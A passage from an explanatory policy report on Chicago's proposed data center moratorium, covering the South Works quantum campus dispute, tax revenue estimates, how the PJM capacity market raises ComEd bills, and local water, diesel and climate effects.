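A second figure of about $1 billion refers to public money. Reed reports $500 million from the state for the park, plus hundreds of millions in tax incentives for participating companies. A November ballot question near the site put the state's possible contribution at about $1 billion. If the park cost only $1 billion, the state would be paying for nearly all of it, so WTTW's figure probably leaves out some planned company and government spending.

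### Who backs the campus, and who opposes it

Governor JB Pritzker is the campus's most prominent supporter and has promoted it as a source of jobs and investment for the Southeast Side. Cook County is contributing property tax breaks worth an estimated $175 million over 30 years, according to Planetizen's *Illinois considers spending $1 billion in taxpayer money on data center* (2026). Johnson's administration has committed $5 million from a city bond for housing and economic development. That is less than 0.1% of $9 billion, but it makes the mayor a minor backer of the project.

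Some neighbors want the campus. CBS News' *South Chicago business hopes new quantum computing campus brings growth to neighborhood* features a local shop that has started selling "quantum donuts". Other residents would accept the project if its developers signed a community benefits agreement, a binding contract that sets out what the neighborhood gets in return.

Southside Together, a community group that has organized against the quantum campus since its announcement in 2024, wants to stop the project. Its objections go beyond data centers. Steelmaking contaminated the ground, and in July a group of University of Chicago scientists called for a halt to construction in a report largely about that contamination (Blaisdell, 2026, *U. of C. Scientists Call for Halt to Quantum Construction*). Residents have also raised the loss of green space, and some suspect that the quantum campus is a data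 center under a more attractive name.

In the November vote, 78% of those who answered opposed the state spending, and 88% wanted the state to ensure a "complete and transparent remediation" of the old mill. The vote was advisory and concerned the state's money rather than the city's, and people can oppose a subsidy without wanting construction to stop. But the result shows that discontent near the site extends well beyond the people who attend protests.

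### Johnson at the August town hall

On August 15, four days after signing his executive order, Johnson went to a town hall that Southside Together had organized at Arnold Mireles Academy. Hundreds of residents came. According to City Bureau, the organizers wanted him to publicly oppose the campus, end existing and future construction permits, reverse a tax rebate that the council had approved, and withdraw the city's $5 million.

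Johnson could not have done all of this himself. City departments issue building permits, but a city that revokes valid ones without finding a violation can expect to be sued. Only the council could undo its tax rebate. But Johnson could have publicly opposed the project and tried to withdraw the $5 million.

Johnson was interrupted repeatedly as he told the crowd that "innovation cannot take place at the expense of environmental justice" and pointed to his new order and his call for a citywide moratorium. He also promised to use the resources of his office and the Department of Environment to work with the coalition and do "what is legally possible" about the development. The crowd booed when he declined to call for a full stop to construction.

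Reed wrote that residents "booed their mayor off stage". In City Bureau's slightly milder account, neighbors jeered as he left. Southside Together said afterward that it appreciated the mayor's public commitment to keep working with residents, and that it would continue organizing until the development was "fully stopped".

Johnson's answer was legally cautious, and perhaps he had little choice. But the residents had asked him to oppose a particular campus, and he offered them a policy on data centers, which helps only if the campus includes one.

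### Would the moratorium stop a data center there?

In 2025, developers announced a one-gigawatt data center for the north end of the South Works site. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so it would be hyperscale by any definition. In August, WTTW News described the data center as part of the quantum park, but City Bureau places it outside the park, on the wider Quantum Shore site.

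The developers' assurances cover only the park. In a letter to the mayor's office, Harley Johnson said the park would not include a data center but did not mention the rest of the site. A company spokesperson would not tell the Chicago Reader whether a data center was still planned there. The mayor went further at the town hall, telling residents the data center was no longer in the plans. City officials said they had received no license applications for one. The mayor may know something the developers have not said publicly, but the letter alone doesn't support his claim.

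The site's zoning still allows data centers. In December 2024, during Johnson's term, the council approved a planned development that lists them among the permitted uses. It bars them as the main use in two sections that total only about 30 acres. For later phases, the developer needs the planning department to approve a site plan, and under the law the planning commissioner "shall" approve one that generally conforms to the 2024 plan. The commissioner can present the site plan to the Chicago Plan Commission as a courtesy, but the council doesn't have to vote again.

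This makes the campus a difficult case for all three of the city's proposed or existing controls:

- The four-department review in Johnson's August order probably wouldn't apply, because Related Midwest already has its planned development, unless the company asked to change it. The order's new conditions on diesel generators still would.
- Conway's ordinance would make data centers get approval as planned developments. Unless it also reopens old approvals, the South Works site may already meet that requirement.
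- Johnson's moratorium would probably block the data center for a year, since the project is far above the size limits and nobody has applied to build it.

Even the moratorium could face a legal challenge. Foley & Lardner (2026) warned developers still awaiting final council approval that a moratorium could delay their projects, but Related Midwest got its approval two years ago and could argue that the city can't now suspend a use the council has already allowed. Illinois courts generally protect owners who have spent substantial sums in good faith, relying on a permit or on the likelihood of getting one. Related Midwest's argument would be stronger for the quantum buildings, which are under construction, than for a data center that has only been announced.

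A year's delay might not matter much, because a project this large could easily take longer than that to arrange its power supply. The moratorium would almost certainly not apply to the quantum park unless servers took up more than a fifth of the floor space in one of its new buildings. Construction there could therefore continue even if the residents who booed Johnson get the citywide pause he promised them.

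To keep a data center off the site permanently, the council would have to remove data centers from the uses it approved in 2024. Related Midwest might fight that, but doing so would be awkward because it let the mayor tell a crowd in a gymnasium that the data center was gone.

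## Critics who say the pause does too much, and what it would cost

Unlike Conway, some opponents of the moratorium want the city to keep allowing new data centers. They include Susana Mendoza, one of Johnson's main rivals for mayor, and the data center industry. Their main argument is that Chicago has a large budget gap and data centers pay taxes. Both points are true, though a one-year pause would probably cost the city much less than the argument implies.

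### Mendoza's objection

Mendoza thinks the backlash against data centers is overblown, according to Talking Points Memo, which paraphrased her position.

Her other objection is that a construction ban ignores the 39 data centers Chicago already has. This is a fair challenge to Johnson, who has to explain why a 40th would be an emergency. But someone who wanted much stricter rules could make the same point.

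Mendoza's figure also weakens the financial case against the pause, because the 39 data centers would keep paying taxes during a moratorium. The city would lose only what new or expanded ones would have paid in that time.

Opposing a building ban suits Mendoza's campaign. In late October she presented what she called a growth plan for Chicago, according to CBS News' *In City Club speech, Chicago mayoral candidate Susana Mendoza touts "growth plan"* (2026).

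### The industry, business groups and unions

The Data Center Coalition was fairly conciliatory in August. In a statement that WTTW read on air, its Midwest lobbyist, Brad Tietz, said he hoped Johnson's order would distinguish companies that use water and energy responsibly from those that don't (WHYY). After Johnson proposed the moratorium in September, Tietz told Kaufmann that it "sends another signal that Chicago is closed for business". The word "another" suggests the industry sees the pause as part of a pattern, which may include Johnson's defeated head tax.

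Tietz also called data centers "net revenue generators", meaning they pay a city more than it spends serving them. This is plausible, since a data center has no resident children who need schools, and its few dozen workers create little traffic. But Tietz gave no figure for Chicago, and a city's accounts leave out residents' costs, such as any increase in their electricity bills.

Tietz told Talamonti that Chicago will never be a significant hub for large-scale data centers, so he found it "perplexing" that Johnson would impose a one-year pause. If Tietz is right about the city's prospects, though, a pause wouldn't drive away much large-scale investment.

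The industry's better argument is that developers who give up on Chicago could build in the suburbs, which would then get the taxes. Elk Grove Village has 20 data centers and five more under construction. In November, the Rolling Meadows city council backed a county tax incentive for a data center despite passionate opposition from residents, according to CBS News' *Rolling Meadows approves data center tax incentive for development over residents' objections* (2026). Developers also can't be sure that the pause will last only a year, because Chicago's council could extend it.

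Business groups wanted more data centers in Chicago well before the moratorium. Kaericher (2023), a senior vice president of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, wrote to the local alderperson in support of a new building at 330 East Cermak Road, across the street from Chicago's best-known data center. Kaericher promised about 70 permanent jobs and $10 million a year in additional property taxes from an investment of more than half a billion dollars. These are a supporter's estimates, made when the project still needed political backing.

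Construction unions have mostly opposed limits on data centers because their members build the centers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reported that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers told its members to lobby Congress against construction bans, which the union said would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers". Other unions disagree, as the headline indicates. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reported that union opposition helped defeat data center regulation in Illinois this year. The failed bills included the POWER Act, which Johnson supports. The Miami Herald described unions and technology companies celebrating together afterward.

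Tietz has used this against the mayor, saying, "The mayor claims to care about union work. He's impacting it with this." The criticism is pointed because Johnson is a former union organizer, but the union members who put him in office were teachers and service workers, who don't build data centers.

President Trump has gone further than any of the local critics. In a social media post that Kaufmann quoted, he wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". He promised that those that accept them would have "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place".

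### What data centers pay in tax

Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, comes close to Trump's description. Data centers provided 38% of the county's revenue in 2025, and it recently cut taxes, according to the National Taxpayers Union, an anti-tax group cited in Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026). Alderperson Gilbert Villegas had Loudoun in mind when he tried to attract data centers to Chicago in 2024, according to Capitol Fax.

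But Chicago can't copy Loudoun's tax system. The county expected more than $1.3 billion in 2026 from a tax on the equipment inside data centers. Illinois law excludes such equipment from property tax, including the servers, which are often the most expensive part. A Chicago data center owes property tax on its land and building, and may owe it on large fixed machinery such as generators and chillers, depending on the outcome of an ongoing legal dispute.

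A new building doesn't automatically bring the city more money, either. Each local government in Illinois sets the total it wants to raise from property taxes, and the county divides that total among owners according to the value of their property. The owner of a new data center pays part of that total, so everyone else pays a little less. The city gains revenue only if the council raises the total, which is easier to do when a new building can cover the increase. The city government also gets only about a quarter of a Chicago property tax bill, while the schools get more than half.

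The best independent evidence on what data centers pay in taxes comes from the suburbs. The Chicago Tribune and the Illinois Answers Project, an investigative newsroom, analyzed 18 data centers near O'Hare for *Data centers near O’Hare win nearly $100M in local tax breaks*, which is available from the Daily Herald. The 18 paid nearly $71 million in property taxes for the 2025 tax year, an average of about $3.9 million each. Tax incentives and reduced valuations saved their owners almost $100 million.

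Tietz says data centers in Elk Grove Village generate four to six times as much property tax as traditional properties. That is an industry figure, but the analysis supports the general point. The property tax on one Northlake site rose from $617,000 a decade ago, when its owners were converting it into a data center, to more than $2 million last year, even with an incentive. But the average Northlake homeowner would have saved more than $2,000 a year if the data centers had received no incentives or reductions. A data center can therefore pay more tax than the previous occupant while its neighbors still pay more than they would if the county taxed it in full.

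A data center's property tax bill depends heavily on its official value, which can be hard to settle. Cook County's assessor, Fritz Kaegi, valued a Microsoft data center in Northlake at nearly $900 million, while the company's appraiser put it at nearly $250 million. The Board of Review, where mayoral candidate George Cardenas is a commissioner, set the value at about $364 million.

The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Assessor's Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (2026) describes the latest round of appeals as a success, with "only minor reductions" for several data centers. But the newspaper analysis found that the board kept Kaegi's value in only four of the 13 data center cases that his deputy personally contested. Kaegi is also leaving office. Pat Hynes, who beat him in the Democratic primary, favors a different approach that could lower data centers' taxes,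 according to Axios' *Data centers could score a break under next assessor* (2026). The revenue Chicago can expect from a new data center may therefore fall, whether or not the council passes a moratorium.

No comparable analysis gives a total for data centers inside Chicago. The closest figure is Villegas's prediction that new construction could one day bring in $50 million to $100 million a year. Johnson's office projects a deficit of $882.4 million for 2027, so even the top of that range would be about 11% of the gap, and most of the money would go to the schools and other local governments. Villegas was also describing years of growth, far more than developers could build in the 12 months a pause would last.

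The electricity tax is more useful to City Hall because the city doesn't have to share the revenue with the schools. Chicago taxes its largest electricity users at roughly 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a data center that drew 50 megawatts around the clock would owe about $1.3 million a year.

### The state's tax break, and the jobs it requires

Illinois has given up much of the sales tax that data centers would otherwise pay. Under a program that began in 2019, owners who invest at least $250 million and create at least 20 permanent jobs pay no state or local sales tax on equipment and building materials for up to 20 years. The jobs must pay at least 120% of the county's average wage. Companies that qualify don't owe Chicago's use tax either, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *Data Center Investment Program 2025 Annual Report*.

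Five of the 34 approved projects are in Chicago. Their owners promised to invest about $1.31 billion and create 109 permanent jobs in return for tax breaks worth an estimated $82 million, or about $750,000 per job. The state calculates the breaks by applying its basic sales tax rate of 6.25% to the promised investment, so the estimate leaves out local sales taxes. Four of the five companies promised 20 jobs, the minimum, and may create more.

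The program's statewide cost is unclear. The annual report estimates $667 million in benefits for all projects through 2025. Roy (2026) cites another report from the same department that puts the incentives at almost $1 billion between 2020 and 2024, alongside more than $15 billion in investment. The higher figure probably reflects what companies actually spent, since the lower one is based on commitments of only $10.7 billion.

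Governor JB Pritzker paused new tax breaks for data centers starting July 1, 2026. Existing agreements continue, and developers can still seek local tax relief. Pritzker says he has no authority to halt construction statewide and asked lawmakers to pass data center reforms in their fall session, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Pritzker to suspend tax breaks for data centers, urging more discussion*.

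Under his pause, a new data center in Chicago would pay sales taxes that earlier ones avoided, so delaying it through Johnson's moratorium could cost the public more. But some developers may not want to build without the tax break, and the moratorium would make no difference to their projects.

Construction accounts for most of the jobs at stake. A report commissioned by the state of Virginia found that a 250,000-square-foot data center employs up to 1,500 local workers for 12 to 18 months and then about 50 full-time staff, half of them contractors, according to Axios' *Illinois mulls pros and cons of data centers* (2025). In its letter about the Cermak Road building, the Illinois Chamber gave a much lower figure of 80 to 120 union construction workers, perhaps because it was counting the people on site at any one time.

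A pause would postpone this work and might send some of it to the suburbs, which matters to an electrician who needs a job this winter. Other downtown projects could employ some of the workers, though. WTTW News reports that developers plan to turn nearly a dozen former office buildings into housing.

### What a year's delay would cost at 300 West Adams

A pause could affect individual projects such as the planned conversion of the landmark at 300 West Adams Street, which opened in 1927 and has about 240,000 square feet. Crain's Chicago Business covered the plan in August, and Preservation Chicago's *THREATENED* reprints the article along with the group's objections.

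The investor Igor Gabal, who leads the project, wants to move the remaining office tenants to floors seven through 12, put servers on floors two through six, and install 10 backup generators on the roof. An electrical vault would replace a ground-floor shop. The data center would draw up to 50 megawatts. It would mainly provide faster connections for downtown businesses, so it could not easily move to Elk Grove Village.

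A committee of the landmarks commission approved the plan on August 6 and sent it to the full commission, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Committee approves plan to convert part of landmark Loop office building* (2026). Gabal hoped to start work by the end of the year. The servers would take up far more than 20% of the building, so the moratorium would probably cover the project unless the council exempted work already under way. If Gabal gets his permits before the council acts, the pause may not cost him anything.

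The building's sale prices show how little it is worth as offices. A previous owner paid $51 million in 2012, and Gabal's group paid $4 million in 2023. Those prices exaggerate the fall, because the earlier owner had kept the land, leaving Gabal's group with a building that comes with rising ground rent. In July 2026 the group sold it for $12.5 million to a new venture between Gabal and an investment firm, Strategic Value Partners. Gabal was on both sides of that sale, so the price is an imperfect guide to the market.

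Two developers bought the former Cboe headquarters at 400 South LaSalle Street for $12 million in 2024 to convert it into a data center, according to The Real Deal's *Prime Group, Capri Interests buy $12M Loop Office for Data Center* (2024). They upgraded the power supply and sold the building a year later for $40 million, according to the brokerage article *400 S. LaSalle Office Conversion Continues The Chicago Data Center Boom*. Investors will evidently pay several times more for an old office building if they can use it as a data center.

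Conversion could also benefit the public through property taxes. Commercial property in Chicago is taxed each year at very roughly 5% of its official market value, so the tax on 300 West Adams would be between $200,000 and $625,000 at its last two sale prices. Figures from the Microsoft dispute can be used to estimate the tax after conversion. Kaegi's office put the development cost of Microsoft's data center at $5,200 per kilowatt of capacity, or $821 million in total, which implies a capacity of about 158 megawatts. The table scales three valuations of that data center to 50 megawatts.

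| Whose valuation | Value per kilowatt | Value of 50 megawatts | Property tax per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's appraiser | $1,600 | $79 million | $4 million |
| Board of Review | $2,300 | $115 million | $5.8 million |
| Assessor's office | $5,200 | $260 million | $13 million |

These estimates are rough because five floors of a century-old tower may be worth less than a suburban campus with the same capacity. An incentive like those in the suburbs, which cut taxable value by 60% for 10 years, would reduce the middle estimate to $2.3 million. Even the lowest estimates are several times what the building's owner probably pays now.

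A year's delay would therefore postpone roughly $4 million to $13 million in property tax, including $1 million to $3 million for the city. With the electricity tax, the city might lose $2 million to $5 million, or at most about half a percent of the projected deficit. It would have to delay several projects of this size to lose revenue equal to even 2% of the deficit. Most of the property tax would have lowered other owners' bills rather than paid for city services, unless the council raised the total amount the city collects.

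The investors have more to lose. Tying up $12.5 million for a year costs them about $1 million in forgone returns at 8%, before ground rent and taxes. If the delay killed the project, much of the $8.5 million increase in price between 2023 and 2026 could disappear.

All of this assumes that the office building would otherwise stay half-empty. Preservation Chicago wants apartments or a hotel instead, and argues that the building's problems are financial rather than physical. The Chicago Tribune's editorial board also opposes converting the building to a data center, because it wants more people downtown. Neither opposes all data centers, and Preservation Chicago suggests putting them in old industrial buildings.

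Gabal says he looked at housing and hotels and found that no other industry would invest what the building needs. The city has subsidized the office-to-apartment conversions nearby, so housing at 300 West Adams would probably need public money too. The housing might be worth paying for, but a budget comparison should count that subsidy as well as the taxes a data center would bring.

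## Do data centers raise bills and strain water and air in Chicago?

Data centers have raised electricity bills in Chicago, but most of those responsible are outside the city. Generator exhaust and noise are local problems that the city could do more about, though there are few measurements of either. Johnson also often mentions water, but the evidence of harm in Chicago is weakest for that concern.

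### How distant data centers affect a Chicago bill

Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility that serves Chicago and the rest of northern Illinois, owns no power plants. It gets electricity through the market that PJM runs across all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and it passes the cost to customers without a markup.

Part of that cost pays power plant owners for capacity, which is a promise to be available when demand peaks, typically on a hot summer afternoon. PJM sets the price in an auction. It forecasts the region's peak demand for a future year, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers from plant owners until it has enough. Every plant it accepts gets the same price, roughly that of the most expensive offer it accepted. When the forecast rises faster than companies build plants, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and the higher price applies to all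 the capacity it buys.

A new data center in Virginia can therefore raise bills in Chicago. An area can have a different price from the rest of the region if the power lines into it are too congested. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists ComEd's territory among the areas where PJM checked for this, but the latest auction set one price for the whole region.

The capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of promised capacity for one day) in the year that began in June 2024. It rose to $269.92 the next year and has been $325 or more in the three auctions since, according to the Citizens Utility Board's *Sustained High PJM Capacity Prices Ramp Up Urgency For Data Center Reform* (2026). All three hit a price cap that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro had negotiated. Without the cap, the December 2025 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more, the trade publication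 Utility Dive reported. PJM has extended the cap to cover prices until 2030.

The latest auction, in July 2026, set the price for the year starting in June 2028. PJM (2026) announced that the auction secured 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires, even at the maximum price. PJM says this means it will have smaller reserves, not that it will necessarily run out of power.

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but only 525 megawatts of the capacity in that auction came from new plants and upgrades. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) attributes this to investors' uncertainty about how fast data centers will grow and how PJM will change its rules. PJM has also been slow to connect plants already waiting in line, and some recent auctions took place less than a year before the capacity was due, which is too late to build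 much.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46%. Bowring described this to a trade news service as "a cost being imposed on all customers" in the region (Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*).

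Much of that cost is for data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects. The monitor found that forecasts of future data centers had raised the price in the December 2025 auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones had raised it by 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility Load Forecasts of Unbuilt Data Centers Costing Customers $47 Billion* (2026). (The $47 billion in that title looks like a mistake, because it is about the total cost of the three auctions before July's, for all customers and from all causes.) Developers often propose the same project in several places, and some of the forecast demand will never appear.

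Sarah Moskowitz of the Citizens Utility Board writes in *Will Illinois meet the moment to rein in data centers* (2026) that data center demand "entirely" caused the price spike that reached ComEd customers in June 2025. That may be defensible for the first year, but the monitor estimates that data centers account for a little more than half of the increase over the 2024 price across all four auctions. The cap complicates the comparison because it kept part of the data centers' effect off customers' bills. Data centers are the main cause of the increase, but Moskowitz's group also blames PJM's slowness in connecting new plants.

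### What it costs a household

A household's monthly capacity cost is the capacity price, times the household's share of peak demand, times the number of days in the month. ComEd gives an example of a customer with a peak share of 2.51 kilowatts, or 0.00251 megawatts, in ComEd's *Understanding Changes to Your Capacity Charge*. At the current price, a 30-day month costs that customer:

$329.17 × 0.00251 × 30 = $24.79

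| Year starting in June | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost at 2.51 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.18 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $20.32 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $24.79 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $25.11 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $24.47 |

ComEd's own figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at $20.94, probably because its rate includes some small adjustments. Most customers don't see this charge on their bills because it is included in their price per kilowatt-hour. Only customers on ComEd's hourly pricing plan see it as a separate item.

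The average household probably pays less than the one in the example. ComEd (2026) said the latest price increase would add $2 to $3 a month to the average residential bill from June 2026. That implies a peak share of about 1.1 to 1.7 kilowatts and a capacity cost of about $11 to $17 a month. If data centers account for 46% of that cost, they add about $5 to $8 a month to the average household's bill.

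A second figure from the market monitor is similar. Data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price of power through the capacity market in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). That is about one cent per kilowatt-hour, or a little over $6 a month for a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours. The figure excludes any effect data centers have on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of transmission lines.

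This amount matters to a household on a tight budget, but it is smaller than some of the rhetoric implies. ComEd's summer supply price was 10.399 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 50% higher than two years earlier, according to the Citizens Utility Board's *Com Ed Summer Power Price Elevated Due to Data Center Energy Demand* (2026). Capacity makes up only about a fifth of the supply price, so other costs must have risen too. ComEd customers also lost a temporary credit, funded by federal tax credits for nuclear plants, that had saved the average household about $13 a month from January through May.

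Another credit, from a state climate law, was worth about a cent per kilowatt-hour in June. It ends in May 2027, according to the Citizens Utility Board's *Why is ComEd's electricity price spiking?* (2026). Bills could therefore rise again that summer, even though the capacity price will barely change.

### Would a halt in Chicago lower the bill?

A 12-month data center moratorium in Chicago would have almost no effect on the capacity price. PJM has already set that price through May 2029, well after a moratorium would end. The next auction, scheduled for December 2026, covers the following year. The council hasn't passed a moratorium, and one would affect that auction only if it changed the demand forecast beforehand.

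Chicago's projects are also small for a market this size. The 50 megawatts planned for 300 West Adams Street are less than 1% of the shortage in the July auction. If a moratorium stopped ten such projects, totaling 500 megawatts, PJM would still be more than 6,000 megawatts short, and the price would very likely stay at the cap.

Jared Patton of the city's Department of Environment told WTTW that Chicago's data centers range from a few megawatts to 100 or more, and called the largest "hyperscale" (WHYY). WTTW News, however, reported that no hyperscale data center operated in the city. The two are probably using different definitions, since Patton also said that Chicago has none of the giant AI training campuses. If the city's 39 data centers averaged 50 megawatts, which is probably too high, they would use 1,950 megawatts, or about 1.3% of the capacity PJM secured for 2028 and less than a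 third of the shortage.

By contrast, hyperscale projects approved elsewhere in Illinois in 2026 would use more than 4,500 megawatts, which is more than Chicago's entire demand, according to *The Illinois Legislature Chooses Data Centers Over You* (2026) by the environmental group Prairie Rivers Network. Some of those projects may be downstate, where a different grid operator runs the market, but the comparison shows that a city ordinance could regulate little of the growth.

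The one-gigawatt data center that developers announced for the old South Works site would use as much power as 20 projects the size of 300 West Adams. Keeping it off the grid would help modestly with bills, but if the developers built it in Indiana or the suburbs instead, Chicago customers would pay the same capacity price as if it were in the city.

Data centers also raise bills through connection costs, which fall more heavily on ComEd's own customers. ComEd has spent more than $3 billion since 2021 to connect large facilities, most or all of them data centers, and their deposits covered about 25% of that, according to Moskowitz. ComEd spreads the rest over everyone's bills, though data centers also pay delivery charges, so over time they should cover more than their deposits. ComEd has since raised some deposits, and it now requires projects of at least 50 megawatts to pay for engineering,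 planning and materials that take a long time to order, according to DLA Piper. A moratorium could save customers some connection costs if the projects it stopped never went ahead, but ComEd would still have to connect any that moved to Elk Grove Village.

Moskowitz draws the same conclusion, though her organization, the Citizens Utility Board, is one of the industry's most persistent critics in Illinois. She calls rising bills a "grid-wide problem" and says that stopping one data center "won't protect a community from skyrocketing power bills". So there is strong evidence that data centers have raised bills in Chicago, but hardly any that data centers in the city itself contributed much to the increase.

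### What PJM and the state could do

PJM has the most direct influence over the capacity price. The Citizens Utility Board wants PJM to make data centers either bring their own new power supply or cut their use when the grid is short of power. The capacity market would then exclude the data centers that agreed to cut back. That would lower the demand forecast that sets the price in all 13 PJM states.

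PJM has accepted part of this idea. According to Utility Dive, its board was preparing in July to ask federal regulators to approve a "connect and manage" system that would let data centers join the grid sooner if they agreed to cut back when demand is high. It also planned a special auction to buy more power supply. The Citizens Utility Board supports making data centers flexible but worries that in the special auction PJM might again buy capacity for data centers that never get built. It wants PJM to buy only for data centers backed by committed money.

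In Illinois, the main proposal is the POWER Act, short for Protecting Our Water, Energy, and Ratepayers. The bill would make data centers pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. During peak demand, they could draw power only in proportion to the new clean energy they had brought to the grid, according to NRDC's *Lawmakers Fail to Pass POWER Act*. DLA Piper also lists water reporting, contributions to an environmental justice fund, and community benefits agreements among the bill's requirements.

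The state bill would do more than a moratorium to hold down Chicago's electric bills, because it covers all of Illinois and addresses who pays. One provision would charge Illinois data centers for the costs they cause in PJM's market. But Illinois can't regulate data centers in Ohio or Virginia, which would keep pushing up the price ComEd customers pay, so the Citizens Utility Board also wants reforms from PJM and a federal law on who pays for transmission lines.

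The Data Center Coalition has offered weaker versions of the same ideas. It suggested that all large water users report their use and that the clean energy requirement be voluntary, with incentives for companies that meet it, according to Miller (2026), in *You can’t make a data centers deal if nobody is talking*. Making the requirement voluntary would make it much weaker.

The POWER Act failed in the spring, and negotiations broke down again in the fall session, Doughterty (2026) reported on December 2 in *Data center inaction*. Ram Villivalam, a state senator from Chicago, sponsors both the POWER Act and a narrower bill that environmental groups call "skinny". Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, reports that the lame duck session in January is the last chance to pass the POWER Act. In November, the House majority leader predicted that a data center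 bill was more likely to pass in January than in the fall, according to Talamonti (2026), in *House leader ‘hoping’ to pass data center bill in January*. If lawmakers don't act in January, supporters will have to start again with a new legislature.

The Illinois Commerce Commission regulates what ComEd charges for delivery, so it could make data centers pay more of their connection costs without a new law, but it doesn't control PJM's auctions. Its investigation into protecting customers from data center costs is due to end by early 2027.

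### Water

Data centers use water mainly for cooling. Many evaporate it, while others recirculate it in a closed loop or cool with air. Systems that use less water often need more electricity, so a rule that saves water can increase demand on the grid.

WTTW News reports that a typical data center uses around 300,000 gallons of water a day from the city's system and that a hyperscale one can use about 5 million, attributing both figures to records it doesn't specify. It isn't clear whether the first figure comes from meters in Chicago or describes a typical American data center. Water use varies a great deal. ABC7 Chicago's *How data centers could positively, negatively impact you* reports that the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, found that some data centers use very little.

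If each of Chicago's 39 data centers used 300,000 gallons of water a day, together they would use 11.7 million gallons. This is a rough ceiling, as many of them are small. Chicago pumps very roughly 750 million gallons of lake water a day for itself and more than 100 suburbs, so the data centers would use about 1.6% of it. If the pumping figure is off by a quarter, their share would still be around 1% to 2%.

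A hyperscale data center that used 5 million gallons of water a day would add about 0.7% to demand. The lake and the treatment plants could probably supply that, but the local mains might need upgrades, particularly at a site like South Works that has been mostly empty for decades. A large data center is a more serious concern in a town that relies on wells.

No measured total of water use by Chicago's data centers appears to be public, though the reporting requirement that the council approved in September may produce better figures. The figures available now don't support Johnson's suggestion that data centers threaten Chicago's water supply, but they do support asking new data centers to use less water. Tovar, the city's chief sustainability officer, has suggested that data centers recycle their water.

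### Generators and cooling equipment

Diesel backup generators are off most of the year, but operators have to test them regularly, and a large data center may run dozens at once during a long power outage. Their exhaust contains fine soot that penetrates deep into the lungs and nitrogen oxides that help form smog.

How much diesel exhaust affects residents depends on how often the generators run and where the exhaust goes. The ten generators planned for the roof of 300 West Adams would affect people on the sidewalk less than a few generators behind a converted store would affect neighbors with bedroom windows at the same height. The largest concentration of data centers is in the South Loop, but the groups most worried about diesel are farther out on the South and Southwest Sides, so they are largely concerned about what developers might build next.

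Patton told WTTW that the zoning code allows data centers without special approval in both manufacturing and commercial districts. A developer could therefore build one in an industrial area next to a neighborhood that already has polluted air. A construction pause would prevent that for a year.

Evidence from elsewhere in the region is mostly anecdotal. Jen Walling, who leads the Illinois Environmental Council, told ABC7 Chicago that people living near data centers in Aurora, a suburb about 40 miles west of downtown, could smell the fuel burning.

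Efforts to lower electricity bills could increase diesel exhaust. If PJM asks data centers to use less power on a hot afternoon, when smog tends to be worst, some may switch to diesel generators rather than turn off servers. The Citizens Utility Board suggests batteries for this or a similar reason. The coalition behind the POWER Act has considered limiting diesel generators to "true emergencies", a proposal it tested in a March poll (Miller (2026), in *Illinoisans overwhelmingly want to impose strict rules on data centers*).

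The generators make noise during tests and outages, while fans and chillers on the roof or beside the building run around the clock. A rural data center can put a wide belt of trees between its equipment and the nearest house. Patton pointed out that a city site doesn't have the space, so developers have to rely on walls, quieter machines or a better location.

Exhaust and noise mostly affect people nearby, so a city law can do more about them than about electricity bills. But there are no published totals for generator emissions or noise at Chicago's data centers, so the case for such a law rests on how the equipment works and on the working group's judgment. Most data centers in the state need an air permit from the Illinois Environmental Protection Agency, according to Trinity Consultants' *Clearing the Air*, and the city issues its own permits. Adding up the limits in those permits could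 fill part of the gap by showing the most that the generators may emit, though not what people breathe.

### The city's climate targets

Chicago's 2022 climate plan aims to cut the city's greenhouse gas emissions to 62% below 2017 levels by 2040. Leaders of the working group warned alderpersons in July that data centers could jeopardize the city's climate goals, Sheridan reported. Moskowitz told them that officials had set clean energy targets "before data centers were really a thing".

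Neither warning included a figure, but a rough estimate is possible. A 50-megawatt data center running at full power all year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours. PJM still gets much of its power from gas and coal, and at about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the data center would cause about 175,000 tons of emissions a year. Chicago emits tens of millions of tons, so one such building would make little difference to the target. The one-gigawatt project at South Works would add about 3.5 million tons, enough to noticeably slow the city's progress toward the target.

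Companies can reduce these figures by buying clean energy, though people disagree about how much credit they deserve. A contract that pays for a new wind farm is a more convincing basis for credit than one that buys power from an existing wind farm. According to Axios' *Gauging the eco effects of Illinois data centers* (2025), Google reported that emissions from its US data centers fell 12% between 2023 and 2024, while an activist group argued that the industry sometimes misrepresents its emissions. Axios found that clear data on energy use and emissions in Illinois "remains elusive".

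A moratorium might help Chicago meet its target, because cities generally count the emissions from electricity used within their borders. A data center that moved to the suburbs would no longer count toward Chicago's total, but power plants would burn the same amount of gas. Johnson would do more for both the climate and electricity bills by getting data centers to pay for new clean power than by keeping them out of the city.

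## Does a city need a pause to write rules?

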